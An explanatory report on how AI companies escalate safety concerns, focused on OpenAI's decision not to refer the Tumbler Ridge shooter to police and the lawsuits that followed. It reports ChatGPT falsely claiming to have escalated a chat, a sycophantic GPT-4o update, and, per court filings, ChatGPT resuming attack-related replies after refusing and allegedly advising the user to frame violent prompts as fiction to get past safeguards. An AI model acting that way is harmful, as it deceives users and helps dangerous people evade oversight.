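# Internal escalation of safety concerns at AI companies, and what happens when senior management overrules staff

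## How a safety concern reaches senior management

At AI companies, the trust and safety team enforces the usage rules, and its work includes reviewing the accounts of users who may be planning violence. Other employees test new models and features before release for ways they could hurt people. When staff in either job find something too serious to settle alone, they escalate it, meaning they pass it to colleagues with more expertise or authority. Senior managers can then accept the recommendation of the responsible safety staff or depart from it. Staff are overruled when anyone with higher authority departs from their recommendation.

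One such case has led to a series of lawsuits. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reviewed a user's account in 2025 and did not alert the police. In February 2026, that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

A concern about a user, if it is escalated far enough, leads to a decision about whether to tell the police, while a concern about a product leads to a decision about whether to release, change or withdraw it. Different staff handle the two kinds of concern, using different evidence.

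### From a flagged chat to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, covers the whole user route. Because it is the company's own description of how the process should work, it is decent evidence of the design but much weaker evidence of what happens in any one case.

If a user spent several evenings asking ChatGPT about attacking a workplace, the chatbot might well decline to help, because OpenAI trains it to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence. But it cannot alert anyone. Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for four years, studied a conversation in which ChatGPT falsely told a distressed user that it had reported the chat and that the chat was now "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Adler found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether the chatbot had gained this ability,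 and the company confirmed that it had not (Fortune, 2025).

The flag comes from separate software. OpenAI uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as threatening or harmless), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. These tools scan users' writing and account activity. No employee has read anything yet, and the response is often automatic too. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the model's reply, and bans accounts only "in a very limited set of circumstances".

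Software of this kind finds only what someone has set it to find. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. A whole category of danger can therefore go unescalated without any manager rejecting a recommendation, because nobody has decided to look for it.

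Members of the public can also report a shared chat, and OpenAI uses automated systems and trained staff to review such reports. In the one available test of this channel, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sent in 20 reports of harmful answers that ChatGPT had given to a supposed 13-year-old. They got one reply, which did not address the problem they had raised, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. A report about a dangerous user might be handled better or worse.

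If the software flags the invented user's conversations, a trained reviewer opens them. OpenAI says the reviewer can see the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. Access is limited and runs through secure systems under confidentiality rules. The reviewer then judges whether the user has broken the usage rules, whether the user may carry out an act of violence, and whether the case needs a more detailed human review or can be dismissed as low risk.

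At this step, a person first tries to work out what the user meant. People use violent words when they write thrillers, ask about last night's news or vent about their boss, and a classifier can detect the words without identifying the intent. The reviewer has more context but still sees mainly what the user typed. From the items on OpenAI's list, the reviewer would not learn that the user owns a gun or has a police record unless the user mentioned it. With so little evidence, some errors are unavoidable. One kind is the false positive, where the company refers a user to the police as dangerous but the user would never have committed violence.

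Other people read ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked internal documents. The conversations they read include some with sensitive personal information. A person may therefore have read a conversation without anyone assessing it for danger.

If the reviewer concludes that the invented user was planning an attack, the next step is a ban, which people fairly low in the company seem to have the authority to impose. In its 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that a "small team" reviews the conversations of users who plan to harm others, and that its members are authorized to act, including by banning accounts. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the company tries to detect new ones. The user can appeal. A ban cannot make the person less dangerous, and it may not keep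 them off the service. OpenAI says it learned only after the Tumbler Ridge shooting that the shooter had a second account.

OpenAI also sends a limited subset of cases, those that show signs of serious real-world harm, to a deeper investigation. Investigators assess the overall risk against "structured criteria", which the company does not list in its April account, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. A user can deserve a ban for breaking the rules and still pose little risk to anyone, which is why OpenAI can say that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user.

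The last step is a law enforcement referral, in which the company reports a user to the police without being asked. Companies also answer requests from the police, which they count separately. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for data other than chat content, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests. The page's headline figures do not include referrals the company made on its own initiative.

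To decide on a referral, the company needs a referral threshold, a written standard that a case must meet. OpenAI's threshold is an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. The company describes its criteria as flexible, since a user may be about to commit an attack without ever stating its target, means and timing in a chat. Flexible criteria leave a good deal to judgement, so it matters who applies them.

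The public record doesn't make clear who at OpenAI decides to report a user to law enforcement. In its April account, OpenAI wrote that "we notify law enforcement" but did not identify who makes that decision. Its 2025 post suggested that the reviewers do, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* likewise reported that a reviewer who finds an imminent threat to others can report the user. But the families suing over Tumbler Ridge allege that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Chris Lehane, who leads the global affairs team responsible for public relations and policy, approve decisions about referrals, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). No court has yet tested that allegation. If it is true, the investigators at the end of this route only recommend whether to refer a user.

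### Self-harm and child abuse material

Two other kinds of case leave the route at different points, and both are useful for comparison.

ChatGPT should point users who seem at risk of suicide to a crisis line or other help. In 2025 OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police. It added a parental alert for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. If the software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parent, sharing only what the parent needs to keep the child safe. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) also mentions that emergency responders might receive that information. In April 2026 the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could receive a similar notice.

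So a company can alert a family member to a concern about self-harm without involving the police, and the family member may be better placed to help than an officer. But the alert has to arrive, and in October 2026 *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the system had failed to deliver alerts.

Child sexual abuse material is handled under a much stricter procedure, which OpenAI described in a 2024 report under the European Union's Digital Services Act. A classifier flags suspect content, the company temporarily removes it, and a human moderator reviews it. If the moderator finds the content illegal, the company removes it permanently and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Nobody has to judge whether reporting it would be wise, and the description includes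 no stage at which an executive weighs the user's privacy or the company's reputation.

OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. A company can evidently run a reporting system at scale when the law requires one and the test for what to report is reasonably clear. Threats of violence are harder to judge than illegal images, because a reviewer must predict what a person will do. Some people still want AI companies to have a duty to warn, which is a legal obligation to alert a potential victim or the authorities to a threat. Such a duty would take part of the decision away from management.

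### How many people do the reading

A route like this needs enough people to staff it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to trawl through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. In 2025 OpenAI itself referred to a "small team", which is consistent with that description. In its April 2026 account, the company gave neither the number of reviewers nor a time limit for opening a flagged conversation.

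Suppose the software scans a million conversations a day and flags one in a thousand, leaving 1,000 for people to review. If each review takes ten minutes, because the reviewer has to look at the surrounding messages and the user's history, a day's flags take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If the software were adjusted to flag twice as many conversations, it would miss fewer real threats, but the company would need 42 reviewers, a longer queue, or faster and shallower reading. ChatGPT's real traffic is far larger than a million conversations a day.

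Managers who set the number of reviewers and the sensitivity of the software therefore influence which cases reach them. A backlog also makes a threshold based on imminence harder to apply, because a threat that was imminent when the user typed it may have passed or been carried out by the time a reviewer reads it.

### What other companies publish

OpenAI's competitors also reserve the right to go to the police. The policies described here date from 2025 or earlier, before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the companies may have revised them since. Google's policy on government requests allowed it to give information to an agency if it reasonably believed this could prevent a death or serious physical harm, with school shootings and bomb threats among its examples. Meta's Community Standards, written for Facebook and its other social networks, committed the company to work with law enforcement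 where it saw a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Anthropic's and xAI's privacy policies had more general clauses permitting disclosure to protect people's safety.

Meta's wording comes closest to a referral threshold, and "genuine risk" is arguably looser than "imminent and credible", since it does not require the danger to be near. The clauses from Google, Anthropic and xAI permit disclosure but do not commit the company to it. A user cannot learn from any of the four wordings who would read the conversation or who would approve the call to the police.

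### From a safety test to a launch decision

The product route starts before a model has users. Staff run capability evaluations, which measure what the model can do, and safety evaluations, which measure how it behaves when someone asks for something harmful. Red teamers, who may come from outside the company, try to make it misbehave. OpenAI's outline of its process places these tests after training and before release.

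The results then go to an internal group, which might recommend releasing the model, releasing it with extra safeguards, or delaying it. The larger developers have published safety frameworks for this stage, which set rules for testing dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to release a model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff made recommendations, the chief executive or a designee made the decision, and a board committee oversaw it. OpenAI also lists a Deployment Safety Board, which it shares with Microsoft, among its internal governance bodies.

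The executive at the end of this route works from test results rather than a chat log. The results concern how a model might behave once very many people use it, and several layers of staff have condensed them. There is usually also a planned launch date, and delaying it has a known cost to the company. In a referral case, by contrast, acting mostly burdens the user, who may get a visit from the police for nothing.

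Outsiders can't always tell which staff are responsible for safety. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, and had given the work to senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, telling the news site TNW that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). TNW noted that the reported arrangement and the one OpenAI described did not obviously conflict. Reporting lines matter because a specialist inside a product group may have to raise a concern first with the person who wants to launch, while one who reports to a head of safety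 has someone senior to take it upward.

Safety staff can also press a concern after launch. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began rolling the update back on 28 April and later wrote that "we didn't catch this before launch". Withdrawing a product is a separate decision from launching it, and by then safety staff can support their case with users' complaints and usage data.

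### Advice, binding decisions and ordinary disagreement

Both routes depend on whether a recommendation is advisory or binding. Management may reject an advisory recommendation without anyone else's consent, while a binding one takes effect unless a named independent body or the law sets it aside. If the chief executive can end the matter by saying no, the recommendation is advisory, however senior the staff who made it and however rarely executives reject such recommendations.

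By this test, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations under the 2025 framework were advisory. The reports of child abuse material come closest to being binding in either route, because the law requires them. Account bans don't fit neatly into either category. Reviewers decide on them themselves rather than making recommendations, but management gave them that authority and could presumably take it back.

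Unlike the everyday arguments of any large company, overruling requires a recommendation from the staff responsible for the question and a contrary decision by someone with the power to make it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the global affairs team overruled it. If a court found these claims true, the case would meet that description.

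In 2025, after research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced troubling findings about heavy users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's safety researchers thought of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, according to three employees cited in MIT Media Lab's copy of the New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had fared.

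In that account, the researchers hesitated, their colleagues had a fair methodological doubt, and the proposal lost momentum. The account does not describe any executive reviewing a formal recommendation and rejecting it, but for users who might have benefited from a reminder, the result was the same. A rule that made safety recommendations binding would not have helped, because nobody had pressed the idea far enough for the rule to apply. A requirement that someone answer such proposals in writing by a fixed date might have helped.

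## OpenAI's decision before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The concern about the future Tumbler Ridge shooter got further than the idea of nudging heavy users to take a break, which faded before any executive had to rule on it. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. Employees had debated whether to tell the police about her, but the company did not. Eight months later she killed eight people and then herself.

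OpenAI has admitted some of this story in letters, press statements and court filings. Journalists have reported more of it, largely from anonymous sources. Plaintiffs have alleged the rest in lawsuits that have not gone to trial, and nearly all the claims about named executives come from those lawsuits.

### The flag, the debate and the ban

Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, and an automated system flagged her posts. Unnamed people familiar with the matter gave this account to The Wall Street Journal for *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026).

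OpenAI has admitted that its abuse detection work identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to AP's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. OPB reported that lawyers for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who suffered catastrophic injuries at the school, described the flag as "gun violence activity and planning". Software applies a label like this before anyone has read the posts, so it is evidence of the kind of alert the reviewers received but only weak evidence of what they concluded. The word "planning" therefore does little to undermine OpenAI's defence that it found no credible and imminent planning, although it looks damaging.

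O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later told the Canadian government that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether the account warranted a referral to the police. OpenAI shut down the account for violating the policies but decided that it did not warrant a referral.

After the account was flagged, about a dozen employees debated what to do, and some were alarmed by the posts, The Wall Street Journal reported. A small team can impose a ban, so the involvement of about a dozen people suggests that someone had already escalated the case. British Columbia, which later sued OpenAI, alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police. The province cites OpenAI whistleblowers who had talked to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*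 (2026). OpenAI has admitted that it considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but it has not publicly confirmed that its investigators urged it to.

Retellings of the Journal's report differ on who made the final choice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, OpenAI's management decided against a referral. Fortune (2026) reports that the dozen staff members debated whether to make one and "ultimately decided not to". The difference may be no more than a journalist's loose phrasing, but it matters because management overruled staff only if managers turned down a recommendation from the investigators. If most of the group came down against a referral, the employees who wanted one lost an argument among colleagues.

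A company spokesperson explained the refusal by saying that the activity did not amount to a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI sets that bar high partly to protect the privacy of users who will never hurt anyone. It confirmed the ban and said it had made no referral in statements covered by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

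### The second account and the attack

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has admitted this, and that its system for spotting banned users who return did not catch her. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. She used the same device for both accounts, according to court documents described in NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). If so, the failure is harder to excuse, because a shared device is one of the more obvious clues that two accounts belong to one person.

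The second account bears on the June decision because staff who lose an argument over referring someone for ambiguous posts can raise the case again if the user later writes something worse. Here they couldn't, because nobody had connected the new account to the old one. According to NPR, plaintiffs allege that in the eight months before the attack Van Rootselaar asked the chatbot over a hundred questions about explosives or altering her firearms, and that it treated them as routine. According to OpenAI, no employee knew that the person asking was someone it had banned for violent content. This later failure was one of detection, and no manager overruled staff about it.

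On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, her former school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant and injured about two dozen others before killing herself.

Local police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms from it, NPR reported. A referral from OpenAI would therefore have reached a force that had information the company's reviewers lacked, though it is unclear whether it would have prevented the attack.

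### What OpenAI admitted afterwards

The Journal's report made the June debate public. On 20 February, ten days after the attack, OpenAI confirmed that it had flagged and banned the account and had considered going to the police. According to Fortune, the company also contacted the RCMP after the shooting to support the investigation.

Four days later Canadian ministers called the company to a meeting, and on 26 February O'Leary followed up with a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation. The letter is the fullest first-hand statement of OpenAI's position in the weeks after the attack. O'Leary wrote that "based on what we could see at that time", the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. She did not mention the debate among employees, any recommendation to call the police, or who had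 made the decision.

The spokesperson had talked about credible and imminent *risk*, while O'Leary wrote about credible and imminent *planning*. A person can pose a serious risk without typing out a plan, and O'Leary presented the flexible criteria that allow for this as a recent change. So in June 2025, the lack of details about a plan probably counted heavily against a referral. If so, employees who wanted to call the police may have been arguing from a general sense of danger when the rule required specifics.

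O'Leary then acknowledged in the letter that under the revised protocol, "we would refer the account banned in June 2025" if the company discovered it today.

O'Leary said that the new rule would lead to a different decision, but did not say that anyone had misapplied the old one. Anyone at OpenAI who reassessed the account in February 2026 would have known what its owner had gone on to do, and hindsight makes ambiguous writing look much clearer. Still, if O'Leary's statement is accurate, any employees who urged a referral in June were closer to the standard the company later adopted than whoever refused the referral.

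In a letter written 16 days after the attack, O'Leary said the company had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so at least some of the revision must have come before the shooting. The company could have rechecked accounts it had recently banned for violence against the looser criteria, but O'Leary did not say whether it had. A second review of the June case might have led to a referral without anyone having to win the original argument over whether to make one.

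O'Leary promised that OpenAI would keep refining the referral protocol with Canadian officials and experts, set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. She did not offer to change who has the final say when the company's investigators want to refer a user and a manager does not.

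Altman apologised in April in a letter that a local newspaper published. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes him as writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Fortune reported that he also thought an apology necessary "to recognize the harm and irreversible loss your community has suffered", and that a spokesperson declined to add anything to the letter. Altman thus acknowledged and expressed regret that OpenAI had not alerted law enforcement. The letter does not establish whether he or anyone else had rejected advice to do so, because a chief executive might apologise in the same words for a decision he learned about only afterwards.

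### From seven lawsuits to forty-one

In April 2026, the families of seven people the shooter killed or injured sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting.

The two sides tried mediation. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, later said that OpenAI had walked away from it, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). He called the company's withdrawal inexcusable and disgraceful, and blamed it for the lawsuits that followed. Eby's government was about to become a plaintiff, so this is one side's account of how the talks ended.

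On 2 September, 30 more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints in federal court in San Francisco. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the new total at 37 claims. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the new plaintiffs alleged OpenAI knew Van Rootselaar was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. OpenAI has admitted making a decision but denies having known of a plan, and the plaintiffs would have to prove that it did.

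Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported on 18 September that the company had responded with dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' and families' cases. Three days later, the province of British Columbia filed its own suit. It wants damages to pay for the recovery, including a replacement school and mental health care. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, the only one of these remedies that could directly affect future referrals.

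When British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced the suit, she said that OpenAI had refused to give the government Van Rootselaar's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province was therefore accusing OpenAI of ignoring a clear warning in conversations that the company had not shown it.

### Who turned the referral down

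The victims who sued in September blame Chris Lehane's global affairs team for overruling the Intelligence and Investigations team, which they say had found a credible threat of gun violence against real people. Lehane is not a defendant, but Deidre Rushlow, a seventh-grade teacher at the school, alleges that he or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. She makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that she believes it but has no direct knowledge of it.

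The Journal's sources described alarmed employees and a debate about calling in the police, and OpenAI has admitted considering a referral, so the investigators plausibly recommended one. The claim about Lehane has weaker support, because the plaintiffs offer it as a belief about how the company approves such decisions. Their lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, told OPB that Lehane was concerned about the political and public relations fallout, but Edelson is an advocate, and Lehane has denied through the company that he took part.

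British Columbia's complaint attributes the decision to Altman and other leaders, without singling out global affairs as the victims do. The two versions are compatible, since Altman could have ratified a decision that Lehane's team had made, but they aren't independent. The province's evidence that leaders overruled staff is what whistleblowers told the Journal. The newspaper report and the province's complaint may well go back to the same few employees, so counting them as two sources would overstate the evidence.

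Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's most specific denial. He told NPR in September that "it is absolutely false to say Chris Lehane was involved" in the original referral decision. He also denied that political or public relations factors played any part, and that the company's investigators report to Lehane. The Intelligence and Investigations team and the legal department both report to Kwon.

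Kwon is well placed to know all this, but is also responsible for the teams whose decision the plaintiffs are challenging, and was speaking for a defendant. The claim about reporting lines is the easiest to check, because an organisation chart or a few emails from June 2025 would confirm or refute it. A claim about who influenced a decision is harder to verify, because an executive can sway a decision without being part of the approval chain.

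If Kwon is right on both points, the victims named the wrong department, but they could still be right that someone senior rejected the investigators' advice. Kwon ruled Lehane out but did not say who made the decision. With investigators and lawyers under the same executive, the refusal could have come from the head of the investigations team, a lawyer, Kwon, or several of them together. No public evidence points to any one of these, and it would be unfair to infer from the reporting lines alone that Kwon made the decision.

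The remedy needed depends on who made the decision. If a manager in the investigators' reporting line applied the written threshold and found that the posts fell short, a better threshold might have changed the outcome, and OpenAI now says it has one. If an executive who handles the company's reputation stepped in, new criteria would help much less, because the same executive could step in again.

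### What the December filings add

OpenAI tried to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations under seal. The defendants cited the RCMP's continuing criminal investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US statute that limits when certain providers may disclose their users' communications. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found none of these sufficient. She noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it, and she allowed redactions only for weapons instructions and references to third parties, according to Bot Mutiny. The order applied to suits by victims, their families and the provincial government, as CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported. But the complete logs, which the province and other public bodies had by then attached to their own complaint, stayed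 sealed while the parties argued over them.

The excerpts appeared on 8 December in a 90-page amended complaint by Mark Stacey, whose wife, Shannda Aviugana-Durand, was the educational assistant who died at the school. *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that his is one of 41 lawsuits over the shooting. The quoted chats are better evidence than his lawyers' argument about them. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, not of inventing the quotations.

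The excerpts from before the ban are the most important for the June decision. In December 2024, Van Rootselaar was asking for violent stories about fictional characters. By May 2025, McIntyre reported, she was discussing a hypothetical attack on West Edmonton Mall, a real shopping centre in Alberta, and asking about its security. ChatGPT at first refused and said it was ending the conversation. After she pushed, it produced 67 more replies in the same thread, including some about how crowded the mall gets and how police might respond to a shooting. Days later, she described a plan to attack an office complex in Calgary, and ChatGPT again refused at first but then continued.

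OpenAI didn't discover Van Rootselaar's second account until 2026, but she created it after the ban, so these exchanges presumably took place on the first account, which staff reviewed a few weeks later. The public record doesn't show whether the reviewers opened them. If they did, the company's statement that it saw no credible and imminent planning is harder to defend, because she had named two real places and described a method for at least one. The company could reply that neither attack happened, that a month had passed, and that people also fantasise about violence in real places. If the reviewers saw only the flagged posts from June, the main fault would be that they were shown too little of the account, and whoever refused the referral may have had little information. O'Leary's phrase "based on what we could see at that time" is consistent with either possibility.

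The excerpts from after the ban show a different weakness. Van Rootselaar talked to ChatGPT about losing her first account. According to filings quoted by NPR, the chatbot suggested that, since no one had contacted her, the ban was probably OpenAI enforcing its terms of service and "not a law enforcement escalation". This guess was correct. When a company bans a user without telling the police, the lack of contact may suggest to the user that the police don't know, and in this case the company's own product helped her draw that inference. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* reports that Stacey also alleges ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present violent prompts as fiction to get around its safeguards. If so, the chatbot was teaching her to write in the way that is hardest for reviewers to judge.

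OpenAI responded in a new motion to dismiss, which EconoTimes dates to 6 December and Bot Mutiny to 7 December. The company's lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. They also disputed the claim that updates in autumn 2025 had made it easier for her to get violent content. They wrote that after those updates she complained about the newer versions and said she would switch to another company's model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent.

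These figures are a reasonable reply to the charge that the chatbot did whatever she asked, but a poor one to the charge that OpenAI should have told someone. The filings cover about 14 months of her conversations, so 1,800 refusals is roughly four a day. A person reading the account might worry about a user who kept getting such refusals. The published total does not show how many refusals concerned violence, or how many came before the June review, which is the more relevant number for judging the decision. A refusal can also be brief. The thread about the Edmonton mall contained one, followed by 67 more replies.

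The lawyers also pointed out that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School or to any plaintiff, EconoTimes reported. This supports OpenAI's claim that it had no legal duty to warn anyone, because it helps the company argue that it could not have identified these victims in advance. It matters less to whether a referral to the police would have been sensible, because OpenAI's revised criteria no longer require the user to name a target, and the police could have started from the user's identity without knowing which school she had in mind.

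Stacey's complaint also newly alleges that the Intelligence and Investigations team's recommendation to refer the first account was rejected twice. The source for this detail is EconoTimes, a minor outlet, and its report is inconsistent: the summary mentions two recommendations, while the text describes one that was rejected twice. Two separate recommendations would suggest that the investigators found more evidence and tried again. A single recommendation rejected twice sounds more like an appeal to someone more senior. Either would be hard to reconcile with the version in which a dozen colleagues discussed the case and settled on a ban. NPR reported the broader allegation that executives reviewed the internal flag and declined to warn Canadian officials.

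In its December motion, OpenAI denied that Altman was involved and that the decision was meant to protect its valuation, its public image or a stock market listing. With Kwon's statement in September, the company has now ruled out both executives the plaintiffs have named, but it has not publicly identified who made the decision. Kwon's denial referred to the "original" referral decision and came three months before Stacey's claim of a second rejection appeared, so it may not cover the second rejection.

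The chats cannot settle this part of the dispute because they contain only what Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT wrote to each other, not what OpenAI's employees said among themselves. The reviewers' notes, the messages between the investigators and their superiors in June 2025, and sworn testimony from the people involved could settle it. The court will hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027. If the cases go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand those records and question executives under oath. If the judge dismisses the cases, the public may never learn who said no.

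## The case for management deciding by a strict threshold

OpenAI defends its decision on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account by saying that the posts fell short of a written rule. That defence reflects the respectable view that senior managers should set a demanding threshold for calling the police and turn down any referral that doesn't meet it, even if the investigators who read the chats are alarmed.

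An investigator mostly sees one frightening conversation at a time, while managers can look across all of them. Managers also answer for the results, both to the users whose chats the company hands over and to the people those users might hurt. If investigators acted on their own sense of alarm, two users who had written much the same thing could be treated differently because different people reviewed their chats. A written threshold prevents that only if someone has the authority to enforce it, so on this view overruling investigators can be ordinary quality control.

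*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes Jason Kwon, who oversees OpenAI's investigators and lawyers, as saying that the two teams "define standards and processes for when to report cases to law enforcement" and then apply them to hard cases. He also said that team members know they may have to make a decision they will think about for the rest of their lives. If that is accurate, management's main job is to approve the rule, and other people usually apply it. Managers have a stronger claim to write the rule than to step into a single case, because when they write it they don't yet know which user it will protect or which decision will embarrass the company.

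### Privacy and mistaken police visits

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement may cause individuals and families. It has also warned that "overenforcement" can be especially distressing for young people, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

That distress can be severe. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had teased her by calling her Mexican replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Her school's surveillance software flagged it, and police arrested her that same morning. Her mother said they interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a jail cell, according to a story carried by Fortune (2025). In DeLand, Florida, another school system flagged a 13-year-old who had allegedly asked ChatGPT how to kill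 a friend in class, and police arrested that student too, according to Gizmodo's *Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT How to Kill His Friend, Police Say*. OpenAI reported neither child, but the cases are decent evidence of how police may react to a child's violent sentence, and there is no obvious reason they would react more gently if an AI company had sent it.

One of OpenAI's own referrals had heavier consequences. The company reported a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He was accused of spending two months telling ChatGPT how he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators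 only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. He may well have been dangerous, but if he wasn't, he spent nearly two months in custody because of a false positive.

These harms alone don't justify a strict threshold, though. If an attack is a thousand times as bad as a mistaken police visit, and referrals would stop half of attacks, then referring a user is worthwhile whenever the chance that they will attack is above about one in 500. A company that counted only these two harms would accept sending police to about 500 harmless people to reach one attacker. Defenders of a strict threshold can argue that some visits do much more harm than this assumes, or that police would stop far fewer than half of attacks. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people type into ChatGPT, including messages from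 people with mental health problems. Still, a very strict threshold needs to be justified by some further harm, probably one to users the police never visit.

### Whether people would stop confiding

Altman (2025) supplied the beginnings of such an argument in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wrote that people talk to AI about "increasingly personal things" and compared these conversations to those people have with doctors and lawyers.

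His argument can be taken further. A man who tells ChatGPT that he keeps imagining hurting his brother might get a crisis line number, or a suggestion that he talk to someone he trusts. If he expects the company to call the police, he may type nothing. The chatbot then can't try to calm him down, and the company doesn't see the warning sign. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so making them even slightly less candid could do more harm than a looser threshold would prevent.

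This is the best argument for a high bar, but the evidence for it is thin. Dazed reported that the podcaster Theo Von told Altman he didn't use ChatGPT much because of privacy concerns, and that Altman said he understood the reluctance. Von is only one person, and his concern was about privacy in general. In September 2026 two users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A strict referral threshold would not help these users, because someone has to read a chat before anyone can decide whether to refer it, and most people whose chats are read will never be close to being referred.

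The comparison with doctors and lawyers is also weaker than it looks. Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* reports that Altman wants the same protections for chatbots so that companies don't have to hand compromising user data to courts. A referral is different because no court has ordered it. CADE's *OpenAI explains approach to privacy, freedom, and teen safety* notes that his own post said threats to life might trigger human review, so OpenAI never offered full confidentiality to people who threaten others. The remaining dispute is over how serious a threat must be to justify an exception.

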